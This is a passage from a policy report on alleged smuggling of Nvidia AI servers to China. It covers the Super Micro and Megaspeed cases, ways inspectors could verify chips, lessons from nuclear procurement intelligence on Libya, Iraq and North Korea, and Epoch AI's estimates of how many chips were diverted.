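Prosecutors do not allege that all of those servers reached China. They give a figure for only one period, late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went there. At the $31,000 a chip implied by earlier accounts of the case, that would be about 16,000 chips. The shipments were rushed because new worldwide chip rules were due on 13 May. In January, Liaw had texted a Company-1 executive that they needed to "speed these up" before then, and offered to ship "all your 512 x B200" by February. In March the executive sent him an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and wrote that he was very concerned. Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders.

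Super Micro's compliance staff noticed how fast the customer was growing. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment says Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. It also says Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to carry out the first inspection in late 2024, and helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

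Super Micro planned a stricter audit for August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly had non-working replicas of the servers set up in Company-1's warehouses, in Super Micro's own boxes. Sun estimated that the job would take about 100 people, and he arranged forklift operators, meals and a bus between the hotel and the warehouse. During the inspection, the compliance employee was elsewhere, at entertainment that Company-1 paid for. Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

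At about $250,000 a server, the 2,107 servers in the count would cost a little over $520 million. That is close to the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in the spring, so the audit may have covered that batch, although the match could be a coincidence. Even if all 2,107 had been real, they would have made up only about a fifth of Company-1's purchases.

In December, BIS sent its own officer to do a post-shipment verification. According to EconoTimes, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker on 18 December, the day before the visit, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers. They put these on the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies. When the officer came, Sun allegedly called himself Michael, said he worked for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

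### One guilty plea and one denial

The three men's cases have since diverged. Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He admitted four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, 2026, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*). The March indictment contained only the first three. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement, which it dates to 12 November, requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027.

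Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the court postponed his trial after it emerged that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro that his lawyer argued could help the defence. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that he is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is still in Taiwan and has not appeared in court, so he has entered no plea.

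Sun's plea establishes that he took part in a conspiracy to get servers to China, but not what Liaw knew. Liaw's lawyers can argue that Sun, hoping for a shorter sentence, has reason to blame somebody senior. Liaw's own text messages may matter more. His reply "That's spectacular!" is damning if he knew the servers were fake, but not if he thought a good customer had passed its audit.

Super Micro is not a defendant. According to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, and it dismissed some sales, technical support and business development staff for breaking company rules. In 2006, Super Micro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai, the city where Khan's traders repacked their centrifuge parts.

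### What the inspectors could have tested

If the allegations are true, the August audit failed because it counted labelled boxes as servers. Counting more of them would not have helped, because the real servers had already gone to China and replicas carried their labels. Switching on any one replica would have exposed the fraud. Even if half of the machines had been real, switching on five at random would have exposed it about 97 per cent of the time.

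The location was suspicious too. An AI server loses value every month it sits in a box, so a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on servers wants to rent them out quickly. Some delay is normal, since new halls often wait for power. But 2,107 servers with eight chips each would need about 33 megawatts, based on the earlier figure of one megawatt per 512 B200s. A hall of that size has a grid connection, a cooling plant and an electricity account. The false leases would have satisfied an auditor who only read them, but not one who called the landlord or asked the power company how much electricity the site was using.

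Serial-number stickers help find mistakes and lost stock, and help trace a machine that turns up in Shanghai. But they are weak proof that a machine is present, because anyone can loosen them with a hair dryer and move them to another machine, so the number to check is the one inside the chip.

Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips has a secret key that the factory builds in and the owner can't read out. An inspector's laptop sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the laptop checks the signature against Nvidia's records. A replica doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid signature. A determined cheat could forward the request over the internet to the real chip in Chengdu and send back its answer, so the inspector should first disconnect the server from the outside network. Checking a server this way takes longer than reading a sticker, but an inspector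 could still check a sample of 29 in a day or two.

People were the other weak point. The auditor in 2024 was allegedly friendly to the customer, the auditor in August 2025 was being entertained, and the head of the Taiwan office managed access for both audits. An inspector who depends on the sales department for introductions, transport and interpretation will see what the sales department wants them to see. Two auditors from an outside firm who gave a day's notice and chose the serial numbers on arrival would have been harder to deceive. Preparing the replicas took about 100 people, by Sun's own estimate, and a workforce that size would be hard to assemble overnight.

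### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Nobody has been charged in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and the dispute is mostly about numbers. Bloomberg and The New York Times put Megaspeed's Nvidia imports at $4.6 billion and reportedly found that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS traced its ownership to a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

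Press reports put the imports at 136,000 GPUs or more, of which Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 uncatalogued, or 37 per cent. At an average of about $34,000 per imported GPU, these would be worth around $1.7 billion.

Such a gap could have several innocent causes. Nvidia may have made its list before Megaspeed had installed everything, with the rest in warehouses or on the way. Megaspeed may have placed servers in other companies' data centres that Nvidia's staff did not visit, or legally resold some within the region. Import records can also overstate the total. If the parent company imports servers into Singapore and then sends them to a Malaysian subsidiary, both countries' customs offices record them, and a machine that comes back from repair may count as a new import. "GPU" may also mean a chip in one record and a board with several chips in another, which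 probably explains the two different totals in the ALX case.

An investigator could check each of these explanations. If the chips were waiting to be installed, crates with the right serial numbers would be in a warehouse. If they had been legally resold, there would be an invoice and a buyer who could show the machines. Comparing serial numbers instead of customs totals would reveal any double counting. If thousands of chips fit none of these explanations, diversion would become the most likely one.

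Sampling can help here only if the inspector draws serial numbers from a list that includes the GPUs Nvidia could not find. Nvidia's catalogue of 86,000 leaves them out, so he may find every GPU he picks from it, however many he checks. If he drew instead from Nvidia's and the server makers' sales records, which cover all 136,000, seven picks would give him a 96 per cent chance of selecting at least one GPU outside the catalogue, and he could then ask Megaspeed where it is.

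### The check in Singapore and the argument over it

In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement had carried out an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The departments did not report the result or a count of chips. A check in Singapore could not have covered servers in Malaysian data centres, so it may have revealed more about the company than about its hardware.

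The agents' later work is disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report based on unnamed officials. The table combines that account with the joint statement and the dates in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who says so |
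|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Both departments |
| May 2025 | Its agents ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Both departments |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS checks the company in Singapore | Both departments |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emails the agents, saying that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, has allowed Nvidia to contact them about the case | Unnamed officials |
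| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help with its own inquiry | Singapore's government |
| Later in 2025 | The Justice Department asks Commerce to pause its work and takes over | Unnamed officials; the departments confirm only that Justice took the lead |

According to the Times, the agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler, who told them to keep strictly to the rules in handling the case. But some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint a prosecution. YAC News, a smaller outlet, goes further in *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), reporting that investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler after the lawyer called him. It also reports that the Commerce Department has not said who gave that order.

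The departments said they were correcting inaccurate reporting, but they did not mention Teter's email or any limit on the agents in their statement. They presented the transfer as the next step after the June check, which is plausible because prosecutors normally lead once a case turns criminal. Prosecutors also often ask other agencies to stop interviewing witnesses, so a pause at their request is weak evidence that anybody was protecting Nvidia.

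The reported rule on contacting Nvidia, if it existed, would be more serious. Nvidia had the serial numbers, the sales records and the catalogue of 86,000 GPUs, and agents who must check with a senior official before each question will ask fewer questions. A more generous reading is that Kessler wanted a single channel because a lawyer had bypassed the investigators. President Trump did not help the department when he said of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

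Nvidia's account of the August contact comes from Teter's email, which described the contact as permitted by Kessler. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion, though this does not establish where the 50,000 GPUs are. Its decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June seems a little at odds with that statement, but a cautious company might well cut off a customer under investigation without thinking it guilty. Nvidia's statements are less reliable here than they would be in another case because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China calls a smear.

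The timing is consistent with Singapore's complaint that it received little American help. Singapore asked for help in September 2025, a month after Teter's email and around the time the case was being reassigned in Washington. While Malaysia investigated exports by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Singapore charged a Chinese national over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips. The charge doesn't show that the servers were connected to Megaspeed.

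Megaspeed announced an audit in November to account for all its restricted GPUs. The audit will be useful if outsiders count the chips and work from Nvidia's sales records. An audit based on Megaspeed's own inventory would show only that the count matches the company's records.

Senior House Democrats gave Lutnick until 1 December to hand over records on Nvidia's contacts with investigators and on the transfer of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). On that date the Justice Department was still leading the criminal investigation and had announced no charges.

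### Officers, access and equipment

Checks on this scale need more people than BIS has had abroad. CNAS's 2025 study of chip smuggling found that one export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. As an invented example, suppose the region has 200 sites with controlled chips, and each check takes two officers a week, including travel and paperwork. Visiting every site once a year would take 400 weeks of officers' time, or about ten officers. One officer, borrowing a colleague for each visit, could check perhaps 40 sites a year if they did nothing else. Ten officers would cost a few million dollars a year, less than the value of one of the consignments that Malaysian customs seized in 2026.

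Inspectors can get access more easily since BIS extended its licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026, because BIS can make inspection a condition of the licence. The buyer then agrees to visits before the chips arrive. The condition should cover every site where the buyer keeps chips, allow visits at a day's notice, and let inspectors switch machines on. For the exempt American-headquartered companies, BIS would have to rely on the exporters' reports or the manufacturer's contract. The host government still has to agree, and a joint team like the one in Singapore makes up for the officers' lack of police powers. C4ADS, too, wants sustained coordination between BIS and governments in the region, and checks on buyers after the sale.

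Inspectors also need a way to stop a buyer from showing them the same servers twice. They can visit all of a company's sites on the same day, or put numbered seals on the servers they have checked that break if somebody moves or opens the machine. With the chips' built-in keys, they could instead repeat the test remotely every week. They would time the reply, because a signal through optical fibre needs more than 30 milliseconds to travel from Johor to Chengdu and back. A chip that replies to a computer in Johor within five milliseconds can't be in Chengdu. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network also causes delays, but it would be a good reason to send an inspector.

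## How accurate procurement intelligence proved once inspectors had access

In a few countries, outsiders have been able to inspect weapons programmes that intelligence agencies had spent years estimating from purchases. Iraq had to admit inspectors after losing the Gulf War in 1991, Libya invited them in December 2003, and North Korea showed some American visitors a single building in 2010. American analysts were nearly right about Libya's equipment, but in 1990 they had missed Iraq's largest enrichment effort, and in 2002 they wrongly believed Iraq had one under way.

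### What Libya had bought

Libya gave the IAEA prompt access to every site the agency asked to see. The table combines the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) with its 2008 report with almost the same title. The IAEA calls the two centrifuge models L-1 and L-2, but they are essentially Khan's P1 and P2.

| Item | What Libya received | How far Libya had got |
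|---|---|---|
| P1 centrifuges | 20 assembled machines in 1997, and parts for 200 more | It had tested single machines and begun three cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) but finished none |
| P2 centrifuges | Two samples in September 2000; from December 2002, large quantities of parts for the 10,000 on order | The parts were still in their boxes, and none of them were rotating parts |
| Uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges enrich as a gas | About 2 of the 20 tonnes it had discussed buying | It had enriched nothing and could not make more |
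| Nuclear weapon design | Drawings and notes in late 2001 or early 2002 | Inspectors found no sign of work on a weapon |

Libya ordered 5,000 P2 centrifuges, then doubled the order. Private experts quoted in *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* (Bonner and Smith, 2004) said that 10,000 working machines could make enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. But Libya had no rotors for the machines it had ordered, and a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium without one. It had a large stock of the steel needed for rotors and had sent technicians abroad for training, so it may have hoped to make the rotors itself.

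Experts quoted in the same article thought Libya's 2 tonnes of uranium would be enough for one small bomb, so a plant making ten bombs' worth a year would have used it up in about five weeks. An analyst with a complete list of Libya's purchases could have spotted both problems from what was missing. But analysts can rarely tell whether an item is missing because the buyer doesn't have it or because nobody saw the purchase.

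The US presidential commission on WMD intelligence called the intelligence work on Libya mostly a success. According to its *Case Study* on Libya, inspections confirmed what American agencies had reported about centrifuge equipment from Khan, the uranium hexafluoride and the key people in the programme. They also confirmed reports from the 1980s that Libya had bought uranium ore concentrate from Niger.

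The forecasts of when Libya could build a bomb were much worse. In 1999 the US agencies jointly estimated that it could have one by 2015 at the earliest. In December 2001, after new intelligence about the programme, they changed the date to 2007. By May 2004 they accepted that 2007 had been unrealistic. The analysts had assumed that Libya would receive foreign help, and the CIA had warned that technical problems could cause delays. But analysts still tended to mistake purchases for capability. The commission blamed this partly on collectors, who sent analysts far more information about purchases than about Libya's engineers and factories. The estimates also gave only the date by which Libya "could" have a weapon, with no indication of how likely that was.

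The analysts' date was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled its centrifuge plant in about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Khan's traders would have had to solve the rotor problem, which their South African workshop had failed to do. Libya would then still have had to turn the uranium into a weapon. The IAEA was surprised by Libya's claim that it had not even assessed the weapon design, but by 2008 the agency had concluded that Libya could not make the components.

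Libya's first account of the programme omitted its early dealings with Khan, which the IAEA learned about only in 2007, from members of the network. Khan had offered centrifuge technology to a Libyan official in January 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry to use it. For much of the early history, the IAEA said only that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning that it had found nothing to contradict them but too little evidence to confirm them.

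Other intelligence services knew much less. Israel National News reported that an Israeli inquiry had harshly criticised the country's services for missing Libya's weapons project, and that the United States and Britain had withheld what they knew.

### The container that arrived in March 2004

Another container of P2 parts reached Libya in March 2004, five months after authorities seized the BBC China's cargo and three months after Libya publicly renounced nuclear weapons. The IAEA disclosed this in a footnote to its May report, writing that the container had "escaped the attention" of the authorities that had seized the ship. Libya told the agency about the container and later sent it out of the country.

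Press accounts disagree about where the container came from. A Reuters story in Business Recorder cited an expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation, who said the parts had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) gave Malaysia as the origin. The BBC China had Turkish parts aboard, which favours the Reuters account. Neither article explains where the container was over the winter.

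American and British agencies had been inside Khan's network for years and had picked out five containers on this one ship. They still missed a sixth, so they probably did not know about every earlier delivery. A diplomat told Reuters that more orders might still be on their way. In August 2004, the IAEA's next report under the same title mentioned a consignment of equipment for handling uranium gas that was meant for Libya but never arrived, which the agency was still investigating. Inspectors learned of the March container because Libya reported it, and they might never have found out if Gaddafi had wanted to keep the parts.

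### Iraq's magnets

In November 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, they based this on having detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. The inspectors who arrived in 1991 found one with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

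The largest part of the programme used electromagnetic isotope separation, a method the United States had developed during the Second World War. A separator fires electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, follow a slightly tighter curve than the heavier ones, so the machine can collect them separately. Iraq was installing 70 large separators at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Eight were running and 17 were being assembled when American aircraft bombed the site. The separators had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent, far below weapons grade. With all 70 working as designed, the plant could have made enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

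Most experts thought Iraq's electromagnetic method of enriching uranium was obsolete. The Los Angeles Times (1991) observed that intelligence agencies had been watching modern methods, and that iron cores and copper wire were too common for anyone to control. Davis and Kay called the failure to consider the electromagnetic method a "major prewar intelligence error". Even during the war, American officers suspected that Tarmiya was a centrifuge or missile plant. Iraq admitted the plant's purpose only after a defector who had worked on the project came forward and photographs showed trucks carrying away the magnets.

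Iraq made many of the components itself but also bought a great deal abroad. The figures below come from *EMIS Procurement* (Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, 2003), which is based partly on what Iraqi officials said after the war.

| Material or part for Tarmiya | Amount required | Amount imported | Imported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper conductors for the magnet coils | About 600 tonnes (the amount ordered) | About 540 tonnes | 90 per cent |
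| Soft iron for the magnets | About 10,000 tonnes | 3,600 tonnes | 36 per cent |
| High-voltage power supplies | Almost 1,500 | About 40 | 3 per cent |

Iraq planned to install 90 separators at Tarmiya, including 20 smaller ones for the final stage of enrichment. An analyst who knew only about the power supplies, but knew about every one imported, would have concluded that Iraq could run two or three separators. Going by the copper, the estimate would have been about 80. The estimate from power supplies is so low because Iraq bought a few from each of seven companies, took some apart and copied them with imported components. Iraq told an American supplier, Universal Voltronics, that it wanted six for radio-frequency heating and testing. Five of the six had the unusually steady voltage that the separators needed.

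Davis and Kay left open whether the quantities should have alarmed intelligence agencies. A few suppliers did have clues. At about the same time, one European foundry received an order for six iron pieces from an Iraqi state company and an order for 28 from another European firm. Six of those 28 were identical to the pieces the Iraqi company had ordered. The foundry might have wondered why two customers wanted the same odd shape, but it would have needed to know a lot about wartime American physics to guess why. The Finnish company that supplied the copper apparently never voiced suspicion, although the Iraqis had worried that such specialised conductors would give them away.

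Iraq's centrifuge imports would have misled an analyst in the opposite direction. Iraq had bought enough aluminium tube for 2,500 casings and 6,000 pumps, and enough iron cores for 10,000 motors, but by 1990 it had built only four centrifuges, two of them with foreign help. Because Iraq had imported so much and handed over so few machines, Davis and Kay, both experienced inspectors, wrongly suspected a hidden centrifuge plant, even with people on the ground. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that the centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991.

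### The aluminium tubes

The surprise of 1991 made American analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. Nuclear experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely meant for the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets, and the IAEA agreed.

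In October 2002 most US agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and they called the aluminium tubes "compelling evidence". The Iraq Survey Group later found no sign that the tubes were for centrifuges and concluded that Iraq's efforts to make rockets best explained the purchase.

The commission's *Case Study* on Iraq shows that the agencies could have worked this out before the war. The tubes were made of the same alloy and had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's rocket experts told the CIA that the tubes were poor material for rockets, but the Army's two main analysts on the subject didn't know the dimensions of the Iraqi model. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused because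 it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The quantity was also odd for a centrifuge programme. Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, and the Department of Energy noted that no country with a secret programme had ever run close to that many. Tubes of this size would have made such inefficient rotors that producing one bomb a year would have required 10,000 to 14,000 machines. An army, however, needs many rockets because each is fired only once.

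CIA analysts argued that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and even the Department of Energy agreed that they could. But an analyst also has to ask how likely the same purchase would be if the goods were for something else:

odds after the purchase = odds before × (chance of this purchase if for centrifuges ÷ chance of this purchase if for rockets)

Suppose an analyst initially thought the tubes were equally likely to be for rockets or centrifuges, and that a rocket programme was ten times as likely as a centrifuge programme to order tubes with exactly a rocket's dimensions. Once the analyst learned that the tubes had those dimensions, the chance that they were for centrifuges would fall to about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows how a purchase that is consistent with a nuclear weapons programme can still be evidence against one.

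Some features of the order looked suspicious. Iraq asked for very precise tubes, although its rocket makers had used rougher ones before and were accepting home-made ones shortly before the war. The Iraq Survey Group put this down largely to bureaucracy and fear, because engineers under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets tightened the specifications so that nobody could blame them. An analyst in Washington could hardly have known that. But the CIA's analysts also reasoned in a way that meant almost nothing Iraq did could have changed their minds. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story, and it suggested that information on the programme was scarce partly because Iraq hid it so well.

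The Department of Energy assessed the tubes correctly but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, including Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, which also have ordinary uses. Reports at the time had linked the magnets to Iraq's missiles.

### North Korea's enrichment plant

North Korea bought aluminium tubes and other parts suitable for centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein found strong evidence that Khan's network had given North Korea centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of possible suppliers. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

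In early 2007, US intelligence officials were still sure that North Korea had tried to acquire the means to enrich uranium, but they were now only moderately confident that the effort was continuing. The mistake over Iraq's tubes had probably made them more careful about inferring from a country's purchases that it had built an enrichment plant. In November 2010, North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker and two colleagues a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at its Yongbyon nuclear site.

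If 10,000 P2s could supply ten weapons a year, 2,000 similar machines could supply about two, so the CIA's figure from 2002 was reasonable for the plant that Hecker saw. The CIA's date for the plant is harder to judge. The North Koreans said they had started building it in 2009, to make reactor fuel. They installed so many centrifuges so quickly that they had probably practised somewhere else, but Hecker could not establish where or when from his visit. The officials who lowered their confidence in 2007 were not necessarily wrong, since they had evidence of purchases but little evidence of a working plant.

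### What purchases could establish

Purchases were good evidence of intent when the goods had few other uses, as with Libya's centrifuges, but poor evidence when the goods suited an ordinary industry or a conventional weapon. American analysts also suspected Libya of reviving a biological weapons programme, partly because it was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors never confirmed this, and every suspect site they visited had a legitimate civilian purpose.

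Known deliveries also set a minimum for the goods a country received, but not for how many working machines it had. Delivery of parts for thousands of P2 centrifuges did not show that Libya had even one working machine from its order. An order is even weaker evidence, because the supplier may never deliver.

The power supplies at Tarmiya show how far such a minimum can fall below the true figure when a state makes or copies parts at home. Analysts can try to allow for this by estimating production capacity, but the results may be rough, as they were for Libya's chemical weapons. US analysts judged from Libya's production capacity and access to ingredients that it had made at most about 100 tonnes of mustard agent, and it declared 24. They also thought it had made about 1,000 aerial bombs of one size, but it declared more than 3,500 unfilled aerial munitions of various kinds. The munitions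 estimate was probably too low, though the commission noted only that the stockpile of agent was smaller than expected.

### Which errors carry over to AI chips

Analysts are unlikely to repeat with AI chips the mistake of taking Iraq's aluminum rocket tubes for centrifuge parts, because a server with eight B200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and is useful mainly for AI and scientific computing. A limit on how much compute a state may hold would cover such a server regardless of what it runs.

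Libya ended up with boxes of parts it could not use. Chinese companies that buy AI servers are unlikely to have that problem, because they have plenty of engineers who can run them. Some chips may sit idle for months, but it is fairly safe to assume that a company that receives chips can use them.

Analysts could easily confuse chip orders with deliveries. Alan Hsu's company in Texas agreed to buy 7,032 chips but paid for only about 2,300, and the $62 million order for Thailand led to no deliveries. Adding up the orders in court papers would overstate China's holdings, much as crediting Libya with the 10,000 centrifuges it ordered would have overstated Libya's.

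Repeating the error of 1990 is a greater danger, because a count of smuggled chips would miss those China makes itself, including Huawei's processors. The March 2004 container suggests that imports could be undercounted too. Analysts who follow one smuggling ring closely may still not know everything it shipped, let alone what other rings shipped.

If investigators cannot find some of Megaspeed's roughly 50,000 uncatalogued processors, they could repeat the CIA's 2002 reasoning about Iraq's aluminum tubes by assuming that the chips are in China and treating every other explanation as a cover story. They can guard against this by deciding in advance what evidence would change their minds.

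Inspectors eventually exposed the mistakes about Iraq and Libya by visiting the sites, opening the boxes and questioning the engineers. No outside inspector has had that kind of access to China's data centres, so nobody has yet been able to compare an estimate of smuggled chips with a count.

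## Estimating how many AI chips have been diverted to China

No count is available from inside China, so analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips from indictments, press investigations and dealers' advertisements. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI put the total at 660,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent probability that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

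Epoch AI reached this number by two routes. The diversion route starts with cases in which chips left legitimate supply chains outside China, and the resale route starts with dealers inside China who sell smuggled chips. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, to see how widely the totals spread. Most of the arithmetic can be done by hand, which makes it easier to see which inputs matter.

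### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI listed 12 cases from 2024 and 2025. It left out attempts known to have failed, such as the $62 million order for Thailand.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Share of the list, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | 50 per cent |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | 39 per cent |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 4 per cent |
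| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 | 2 per cent |
| An alleged smuggler called "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 | 2 per cent |
| Seven smaller cases | about 8,200 | about 7,900 | 3 per cent |
| Epoch AI's total, from rounded figures | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

This total is neither a lower nor an upper bound on smuggling. Some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, but the list also omits every scheme that nobody has exposed. Epoch AI corrects for both problems. It multiplies the total by the share of the allegations it expects to be accurate, about 80 per cent, and divides the result by the share of all smuggling it thinks has come to light:

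282,000 × 0.8 = 225,600

| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2,256,000 |
| 25 per cent | 902,000 |
| 80 per cent | 282,000 |

Epoch AI's middle value for the detection rate is about 25 per cent, but its median estimate for the diversion route is about 530,000 H100e, well below 902,000. This is mainly because it discounts the two largest cases further. Prosecutors wrote that Super Micro's customer sent most of its $2.5 billion worth of servers on to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them went there. For Megaspeed, it allows for anything from none to all of the 50,000 chips, because the only evidence is that Nvidia could not find them.

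Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. With 30,000 for the other ten cases, the list comes to 191,000, and the same calculation gives:

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 611,000

That closes more than three-quarters of the gap. Epoch AI also allows for doubt about each of the smaller cases, which probably explains much of the rest.

At a 25 per cent detection rate, every H100e on the list adds 3.2 to the total, so a mistake about one large case greatly changes the estimate. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of the missing chips by visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses. Nvidia has not said how many it found there, and two of the eight data-centre operators it said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia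 is right and the case comes off the list, the simple estimate falls from 902,000 to 547,000 H100e.

### Where the detection rate comes from

The total from the diversion route depends more on the detection rate than on any other number. Varying the accuracy of the allegations across Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, from 61 to 94 per cent, changes the total by a factor of about one and a half, while varying the detection rate from 10 to 80 per cent changes it by a factor of eight.

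Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It considered these crimes more similar to chip smuggling than drug smuggling is, because chip smugglers also commit financial fraud. It also argued that detecting a scheme is easier than stopping a shipment, since catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. The Hao Global case fits this argument, because investigators who had stopped one of the company's shipments could use payment records to reconstruct its other orders.

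The comparison with tax evasion is still weak. Tax authorities can audit people at random to see how much evasion their usual checks miss. Officials could similarly draw chip serial numbers at random from Nvidia's sales records and visit the buyers, but nobody has published such a survey. Detection also takes time. More than a year passed between the first holds on Super Micro's shipments and the indictment, so some smuggling from 2025 had probably not been discovered by April 2026.

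A single detection rate also treats large and small schemes alike. A company that buys $2.5 billion of servers is surely more likely to attract attention than a dealer who sells 50 chips a month. Suppose 80 per cent of smuggling by very large buyers has come to light, but only 10 per cent of smuggling by everyone else. With the reduced figures for Super Micro and Megaspeed, the total would be about 160,000 H100e from very large buyers and 240,000 from everyone else, or 400,000 instead of 611,000. These rates are invented, but they are no less plausible than a uniform 25 per cent.

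Epoch AI's study contains two ranges for the rate, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The model probably uses the note's range, because its geometric midpoint (the square root of 10 × 60) is 24.5 per cent, the same as the median in the note.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000 H100e. That is a little strong, since the 90 per cent interval for the diversion route alone starts at 180,000.

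### Counting dealers in China

Dealers in China can advertise smuggled chips fairly openly because selling them there is legal. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11 of them. CNAS used such reports in its 2025 study to estimate smuggling in 2024, and Epoch AI later adopted much of its method.

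CNAS started from about 70 sellers and assumed that the true number might be roughly half or double that, giving a range of 38 to 150. The count could be too high because some advertisers have nothing to sell or run several shops, or too low because some of the largest dealers may not advertise. CNAS also assumed that the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The low end comes from averaging news reports, and the high end allows for orders as large as some dealers described.

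Epoch AI adds one more step. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, as the Chengdu developer did, and reporters who interview dealers will not hear about those chips. It assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and scales the result up accordingly. With the geometric midpoints of CNAS's ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, the sum for 2024 is:

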